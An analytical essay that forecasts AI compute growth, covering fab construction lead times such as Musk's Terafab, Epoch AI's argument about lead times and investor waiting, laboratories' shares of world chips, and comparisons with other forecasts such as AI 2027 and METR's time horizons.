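The Liberty ship program and the Manhattan Project are famous because they worked, so a list of such cases makes fast expansion look more common than it is. People who argue that AI capacity can expand very quickly often cite these two.

Suppose 100 programmes try to raise output tenfold in three years and ten succeed. Historians write about eight of the successes and nine of the 90 failures. A reader who collects all 17 accounts will find a success rate of 47%, although the true rate is 10%.

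American aircraft production in the First World War is a less famous case. In 1917 Congress voted $640 million for aircraft, and officials planned to make more than 22,000. Only a few hundred American-built combat planes had reached the front by the end of the war. Total output rose from about 400 planes in 1916 to about 14,000 in 1918, which is a very large expansion by the usual measure, but the starting figure was tiny and most of the planes were trainers.

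Low starting points inflate growth rates in other cases too. Chinese polysilicon output rose roughly a thousandfold between 2005 and 2011, because China made only about 80 tonnes in 2005. TSMC starts from a far larger base, so it can't grow by a similar multiple.

Counting from May 1940 also understates the lead time, which was somewhat longer than two and a half years, because British and French orders were already paying for new American aircraft and engine plants before then. The table is biased toward successes because its cases weren't drawn at random. Including the shells makes it more balanced, but one failure isn't enough to estimate how common failures are.

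### When will Terafab make chips in volume?

Elon Musk's Terafab is a good test of the method. Musk is targeting volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the dates "very aggressive" and said only that success by then was "in the set of possible outcomes", according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. A forecaster should therefore treat the target as close to Musk's best case.

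The start date is slightly unclear. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, counted the $16.8 billion first phase as started in October 2026. But KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County* reports that the construction window opened on 1 December and runs to the end of 2028, and that the county was still reviewing permits. Musk's target date is about 22 months after 1 December.

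The average construction times in VerWey's study of 635 fabs would put the start of production at these dates:

| Average used | Days | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1990–2020 | 584 | July 2028 |
| World, 1990–2020 | 682 | October 2028 |
| United States, 2010s | 918 | June 2029 |

Musk's date would thus be about average for the world, but it is eight months too early for the United States. Large American fabs begun since 2020 have also taken longer than 918 days:

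| Fab | Construction began | Production began | Months | Original target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first fab) | April 2021 | Q4 2024 | About 43 | 2024 |
| Intel, Arizona (Fab 52) | September 2021 | October 2025 | About 49 | 2024 |
| Texas Instruments, Sherman (first fab) | May 2022 | December 2025 | 43 | Full production in 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor | 2022 | Not by the end of 2025 | More than 40 | Second half of 2024 |

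The Texas Instruments fab is a useful comparison because it is in the same state as Terafab and makes older, easier chips. Its start date and target come from The Center Square's *Texas Instruments breaks ground on new semiconductor plant in Sherman*. The table leaves out Intel's Ohio fabs, which are running at least five years late. Intel slowed them mostly because it lacked customers and money, but Terafab could run into similar problems, so omitting them may make the class look slightly too fast.

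About 45 months is a reasonable middle for this class. Musk's own estimate deserves some weight, since xAI built Colossus in 122 days, but his companies have often missed their dates. With *r* at 0.3, the formula gives

*45 + 0.3 × (22 − 45) = 38 months*

One strong reason to adjust this upwards is that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has ever run a large chip fab, and Terafab is due to use Intel's new 14A process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). TSMC needed about 43 months in Arizona even with a process it already ran in Taiwan, so adding six months seems modest.

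| Assumption | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | December 2026 | December 2026 | June 2027, after permit delays |
| Months from start to first production | 30 (US average, 2010s) | 38 (formula above) | 49 (Intel's Fab 52) |
| Extra months for a new operator and process | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| **Volume production begins** | **June 2029** | **August 2030** | **July 2032** |

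Terafab has perhaps a two-in-three chance of starting volume production within this range. It has about a 10% chance of starting earlier, including about a 5% chance of meeting Musk's target, and nearly a 25% chance of starting after July 2032 or never making chips in volume. These percentages are judgements, because four recent fabs are too few for reliable statistics. Full output would normally come a year or two after volume production starts.

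Machine installation provides a separate check. TSMC's first Arizona building was ready for machines after 20 months. At the same pace, the main Terafab site would be ready in August 2028. TSMC then took one year to reach volume production in Kaohsiung and two in Arizona. At those rates, Terafab would reach volume production between August 2029 and August 2030.

Applying the average delay for large dams to Musk's 22 months gives August 2029. That is probably too early, since a typical dam plan, unlike Musk's, isn't meant to be "very aggressive".

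Terafab's first EUV machine is reportedly due in mid-2027. That would be unusually early for a building started in December 2026, so the machine may be going to the project's research site in Austin. If machines move into the main building by the end of 2027, the whole forecast range should move several months earlier. A deal for TSMC or Intel to run part of the site would also justify an earlier date.

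### Does AI have a reference class at all?

Some people argue that AI is too unusual to forecast from past expansions, because no industry has spent so much private money so quickly on machines this complex, and because AI may help to design chips or run factories. A more general objection, which philosophers call the reference class problem, is that a project belongs to several classes and the forecast depends on which one is used. Terafab, for example, is a fab, an American megaproject and a Musk company, and the data don't show which class gives the right forecast.

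In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg describes a "uniqueness bias" that leads managers to think they have nothing to learn from other projects. He would see the claim that AI is unique as an example. He cites research that managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse. That belief may not have caused the poor performance, because managers with unusually hard projects are also more likely to call them unique. But planners of genuinely new projects have little experience of their own to correct their optimism, so they have more to gain from the records of other projects.

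The choice of reference class changes the forecast, but often not by enough to make it useless. Based on VerWey's averages and the recent American fabs, Terafab would start between mid-2028 and early 2031. None of these comparisons supports a 2027 start, and a forecaster who expects 2035 would need a reason beyond normal construction delays, such as a collapse in demand.

Past expansions also suggest rough limits on how fast the AI chip industry can grow. In wartime, a tenfold rise in the number of ships or aircraft took two to two and a half years, with state money and the use of factories that had stopped making cars. In peacetime, a tenfold rise in solar silicon took five or six years. TSMC's packaging capacity is on course to grow about sevenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026. At that pace, a tenfold rise would take about three and a half years, which is between the wartime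 and solar figures, but packaging lines are much quicker to add than fabs.

A tenfold increase in leading-edge wafer production within two years would be faster than the growth the American war economy achieved with much simpler products. It could happen if AI or robots removed the slowest steps, such as installing machines and raising yields. The first sign would be new fabs opening in much less than the 43 to 49 months that recent American projects took from the start of construction.

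## Forecasting compute growth when lead times lengthen

A long lead time delays growth only once if buyers keep ordering early, but it slows growth permanently if they wait to see each expansion pay off before ordering the next. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that AI investors will mostly wait. At the growth rate of the time, a leading laboratory would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch forecast that this would happen around 2035.

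### Epoch AI's argument

Epoch assumes that investors will expand in steps because nobody knows what a much larger cluster would earn. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch thinks tenfold steps are more realistic, since a mistake would cost far less.

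It also assumes that investors wait until the products of one step are on the market before they pay for the next. And it expects that wait to get longer, because each larger step runs into a slower part of the supply chain:

| What a laboratory has to do | Value of its compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
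| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a chipmaker to upgrade a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a chipmaker to build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These times roughly match how long real data centres and fabs take to build. But the figure for power plants now looks too short, because a large gas turbine ordered in late 2026 won't arrive until about 2031.

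Epoch concludes that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold rise in compute. This figure depends heavily on the last row, the new fab. A straight line through the midpoints of the bottom five rows gives 1.15 years per tenfold rise, but only 0.8 years without the fab.

The last row is also the hardest to apply to a single laboratory, because chipmakers build fabs for all their customers. The four hyperscalers' capex for 2026 is already more than twice the $300 billion in that row, and TSMC has started several new fabs without waiting for any one laboratory to grow that large. Chipmakers may therefore start building the fab a laboratory needs years before the laboratory reaches that size.

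### From $15 billion to a trillion dollars

Epoch put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion in 2025 and its growth at 2.2 times a year. The growth rate comes from OpenAI's annual spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, the time to a trillion dollars is

*log(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ log(2.2) = 5.3 years*

Counting from mid-2025, that is late 2030. Lead times grow by a year with each tenfold increase, so the 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, would make them 1.8 years longer by the end. Adding that delay once gives the second half of 2032, three years before Epoch's date.

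Epoch describes its method only in words, saying that the delays "accumulate". One reading reproduces its result. Suppose OpenAI expands in rounds of 2.2 times and starts each round only when it has seen the results of the last. A round takes one year at $15 billion. At $150 billion the lead time is a year longer, so a round takes two years, and near a trillion dollars it takes 2.8. The extra time in all the rounds adds up:

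*total time = t + 0.342 × t² ÷ 2*

Here *t* is the time on the old trend, 5.3 years, and 0.342 is the number of tenfold steps in one round, log₁₀(2.2). The total is 10.2 years, ending in the second half of 2035. Annual growth falls from 2.2 times to about 1.5 times at $150 billion and 1.3 times at $1 trillion.

The two answers differ because they apply to different buyers. If OpenAI kept placing orders on the old schedule, without waiting for results from earlier ones, every order would arrive late and the delay would be 1.8 years. Waiting for those results before ordering more adds the other three years.

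Epoch isn't consistent about how quickly lead times grow. Near the end of the essay it says that they might rise by only 4 months per tenfold step "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate is a year. The difference matters:

| Extra lead time per tenfold rise | A trillion dollars if OpenAI keeps ordering | A trillion dollars if it waits for results |
|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 | Late 2030 |
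| 4 months | Mid-2031 | Mid-2032 |
| 8 months | Early 2032 | Early 2034 |
| 12 months | Second half of 2032 | Second half of 2035 |

The forecast depends just as much on the starting figure. OpenAI had roughly 1.1 GW of capacity in mid-2025, assuming capacity grew steadily that year. At the $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch's later cost model, that capacity would have cost about $40 billion, including buildings as well as chips. Starting from $40 billion, the old trend reaches a trillion dollars in the second half of 2029, and the version that includes waiting reaches it in mid-2032. A forecaster who accepts all of Epoch's premises could still expect a trillion-dollar stock three years before Epoch does.

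### Dollars, gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Compute growth can look slow or fast depending on the unit. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into H100-equivalents. The spending figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending during the year | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4 times |
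| Power capacity at year-end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2 times |
| H100-equivalents at year-end | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5 times |

Computing power grew fastest because new chips do more computing per watt and per dollar. A server with Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 1,830 watts per chip, compared with 1,275 for an H100, but each GB200 does about 2.5 times as much work, which reduces the power needed per H100-equivalent by 43%. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on GB200s in late 2025 bought about 1.8 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s and H200s. Timing also contributes, because spending covers the whole year and capacity is measured at the end of it.

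None of the three units is precise. A figure in gigawatts may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment or the whole site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a site's total draw at about twice the rated power of its chips. Epoch thinks OpenAI's figures cover the computing equipment. H100-equivalents compare chips by their specified number of 8-bit calculations per second, a speed that real software seldom reaches.

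The growth rate of OpenAI's computing power is less certain than its level at the end of 2025. Epoch also estimates computing power from OpenAI's cloud bill. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the figure in the table, but 506,000 for the end of 2024, which is higher than the table's figure. These estimates imply that computing power grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2025, rather than 4.5.

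Epoch's lead-time forecast is in dollars. A slowdown in spending would be milder when measured in computing power, because each dollar buys more over time. In 2025, hyperscalers' capex rose by about 70%, and the computing power added worldwide was 2.7 times the previous year's, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much as the year before. If that improvement continued and spending grew by 50% a year, the computing power added would still grow 2.4-fold each year. It would nearly double each year if the improvement were only 30%, which Epoch gives as the historical annual average for AI chips.

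### How the forecast has fared so far

OpenAI's spending has grown faster since the forecast. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The old trend would have put 2026 spending at $36 billion, and Epoch's slower path at about $32 billion. Some outside analysts expect OpenAI to have 5–6 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2026, which would be another tripling.

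This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but it is a weak test of the forecast for the 2030s, because buyers arranged much of the new capacity a year or two before it opened in 2026 and the two paths don't diverge much until later in the decade.

The worldwide figures are less clear. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of all AI chips had grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had grown 2.6 times over the latest year.

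That apparently steady slowdown is mostly an after-effect of 2023, when the first rush to buy H100s increased quarterly additions about sixfold in a year. Epoch AI finds that additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 13 million of them that year. If additions kept growing at exactly 2.5 times a year, chipmakers would sell another 33 million in 2026, for a total of 53 million, or 2.7 times the total a year earlier. Growth in the total would therefore fall from 3 times to 2.7 even if chipmakers met no new obstacles.

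Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in additions, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a gap between product generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by July. Shipments of Google's TPU chips through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Growth at single sites has not slowed. Epoch finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year.

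At least until recently, investors didn't wait for proof of returns. The four hyperscalers spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. They had been able to pay for most of their expansion out of profits, so their managers didn't need much permission from investors. That is changing. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after capex in the third quarter of 2025 and a shortfall of $45.2 billion a year later.

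The four companies lost $900 billion in market value after reporting these results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, so investors were reacting to the cost of the expansion even though some returns had arrived. The first serious test of Epoch's assumption that investors wait for results should therefore come in 2027.

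Laboratories without large profits already depend on outside money. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, OpenAI tried to build its own data centres in 2025 but found that lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. ServerNews reports that OpenAI also says it increases investment in line with results and demand, which is close to what Epoch assumes.

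OpenAI's own plans imply a slowdown. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that the company has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 and that a company memo gives a target of 30 GW by 2030. If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 30 GW at the end of 2030, its growth will fall from about 2.5 times a year to 1.4 times.

StartupCafe's *OpenAI estimează cheltuieli de 600 miliarde dolari pentru capacitate de calcul*, citing a Reuters source, reports that OpenAI aims to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and starts with the $50 billion planned for 2026, spending would have to grow by about 45% a year.

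But 30 GW would cost about $1.1 trillion to build at Epoch's prices, so OpenAI's plan would still reach a trillion-dollar stock of compute in 2030, as the old trend implied. OpenAI can plan this with $600 billion because it rents most of its compute and pays over many years. Growth would slow roughly as Epoch predicts, but only after two years of being much faster than Epoch expected.

### When laboratories run out of other users' chips

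A laboratory can get more compute within months by taking over chips that somebody else is using. Anthropic did this in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI argues that such opportunities will run out, which would slow the growth of laboratories' compute even if investors remained willing to fund it.

Much of the existing compute is still left to take over. The table gives Epoch's estimates for the five developers it considers to have the most compute, with each developer's share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

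| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world compute in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

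Together they had about 38%. If chips start work six months after sale instead of three, their share rises to about half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and many other services.

Epoch illustrates the limit with OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives them a combined share of 20% and assumes that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so that they grow a third faster:

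*share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ*

The share is 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, when the two companies would have every AI chip in the world. They would have to slow down well before that, because other users have long contracts and valuable uses of their own. The result is very sensitive to the growth rates:

| The two laboratories' growth | World growth | Years to a 50% share | Years to a 100% share |
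|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 3 times | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 4 times a year | 2.6 times | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 times a year | 2.6 times | 6.4 | 11.2 |

In 2025 the two companies' share rose faster than in Epoch's example. Their compute grew from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents to 2.9 million, or from 9% to 15% of all the AI chips ever sold. They can't keep that up for long. If the world's compute grew 2.6 times a year and theirs still grew about 4 times, they would have half of the world's compute in early 2028.

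After that, the laboratories could grow only about as fast as chipmakers add capacity. To keep quadrupling compute each year, the industry would have to increase capex about 2.5-fold a year, assuming that each dollar buys 1.6 times as much compute every year. Capex of $1 trillion in 2027 would become $6.3 trillion in 2029, more than 5% of the world's current economic output. Epoch thinks capex could grow that fast only if AI greatly sped up the economy. Even without that, it expects progress to continue, because constant capex would keep adding chips, and newer chips would be better.

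This limit would also make Epoch's lead-time argument more accurate. Whatever its budget, a laboratory that can rent somebody else's cluster doesn't have to wait for a new fab until it has rented most of what is available.

### How other forecasts treat the delays

Romeo Dean wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress. He expects the world's AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and a leading company's compute to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Dean estimates what chipmakers can produce and divides it among the users. He doesn't need to model lengthening lead times, because a fab that nobody had started by 2025 would add little by the end of 2027. World compute has so far grown faster than he predicted. But extending his growth rates into the 2030s would assume that chipmakers had already ordered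 the necessary fabs.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. In the model, the largest training runs grow quickly at first by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once that share stops rising, further growth depends on producing more chips and designing better ones. Epoch's argument about laboratories' shares is much the same. Davidson limits how fast spending can grow each year but doesn't model individual fabs or power plants, so his results depend on whether those limits are realistic.

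In Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates investment in AI and its effect on the economy, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI's essay calls this result dubious. GATE makes very fast expansion more expensive, but it doesn't explicitly include steps that must happen in sequence, so a rich enough investor can always expand faster by paying more. In reality, if a fab takes four years to build, spending more in 2026 can't make it produce wafers in 2027.

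In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examine how slower compute growth would affect AI's abilities. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon figures come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, and conclude that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute.

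In an example from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model has a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, it takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, to reach tasks that take a month. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the doubling time would rise to 436 days under the proportional rule, and the wait to 9.6 years. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, Whitfill and colleagues find that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

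Evidence from 2026 makes the rule look too strict. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The growth rate of OpenAI's compute hasn't more than doubled to match. Whitfill and colleagues also assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a smaller effect, in which limits on compute slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and more work on algorithms makes up part of the loss.

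### Ordering before the returns are known

The simplest objection to Epoch's forecast is that buyers are already placing orders without waiting. OpenAI had 1.9 GW running at the end of 2025 but has since said that it reached its 2029 goal of 10 GW in the United States, with 3 GW contracted in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The goal must therefore refer mostly to capacity under contract. In August OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Alphabet has also made $924 billion of purchase commitments.

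Buyers also learn about returns before the next cluster opens. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. That growth gives investors a good reason to pay for a new data centre long before the last one is finished. Epoch itself says better benchmarks or a better understanding of how compute affects economic output could reduce the need to wait.

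Contracted capacity doesn't always get built. OpenAI paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway. When OpenAI leases a campus, the owner and its lenders have to spend the money before anyone knows what AI will earn in 2030. They may do this for a data centre, which takes a year or two to build. Chipmakers, whose fabs take much longer, have been more cautious.

Early ordering has therefore weakened the assumption about waiting more than the assumption about lead times. In the earlier calculation, a buyer who never waits reaches a trillion dollars in the second half of 2032 instead of 2035, which is still later than on the old trend.

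### State programmes and automation

A government could remove most of the waiting. Epoch mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" with massive upfront spending. If a government promised to buy the output of new fabs regardless of AI demand, chipmakers could start building them at once. The government could also speed up permits, give AI sites priority for power, and make chipmakers switch existing lines from phone chips to AI chips.

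Epoch points out that there is little evidence on how much time extra money would save. The wartime programmes suggest that it can save a lot of time on simpler products. But a fab would still need EUV machines, and ASML's new campus won't be finished until 2029 at the earliest. A programme that began in 2027 would probably increase compute much more in 2032 than in 2029.

Automation could shorten lead times. Robots might speed up construction, and AI might improve building designs or find the causes of low yields. Suppose a fab takes two and a half years to build and another year and a half to ramp up production. If robots cut construction time by a third and AI halves the ramp-up time, the total falls from four years to about 2.4.

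AI that only helps engineers design the building would save far less time, because design can overlap with permits and site preparation. The construction robots would also have to be manufactured first, which requires separate factories.

The benefits would also arrive too late to prevent a slowdown in 2028 or 2029. If, from the start of 2029, AI could shorten fab projects to 2.4 years, the first chips from those fabs would reach full production around the middle of 2031.

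Better software can expand AI capacity sooner than new hardware can. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If AI makes its own software more efficient, a laboratory can do more with the chips it already has, without waiting for new buildings, turbines or fabs.
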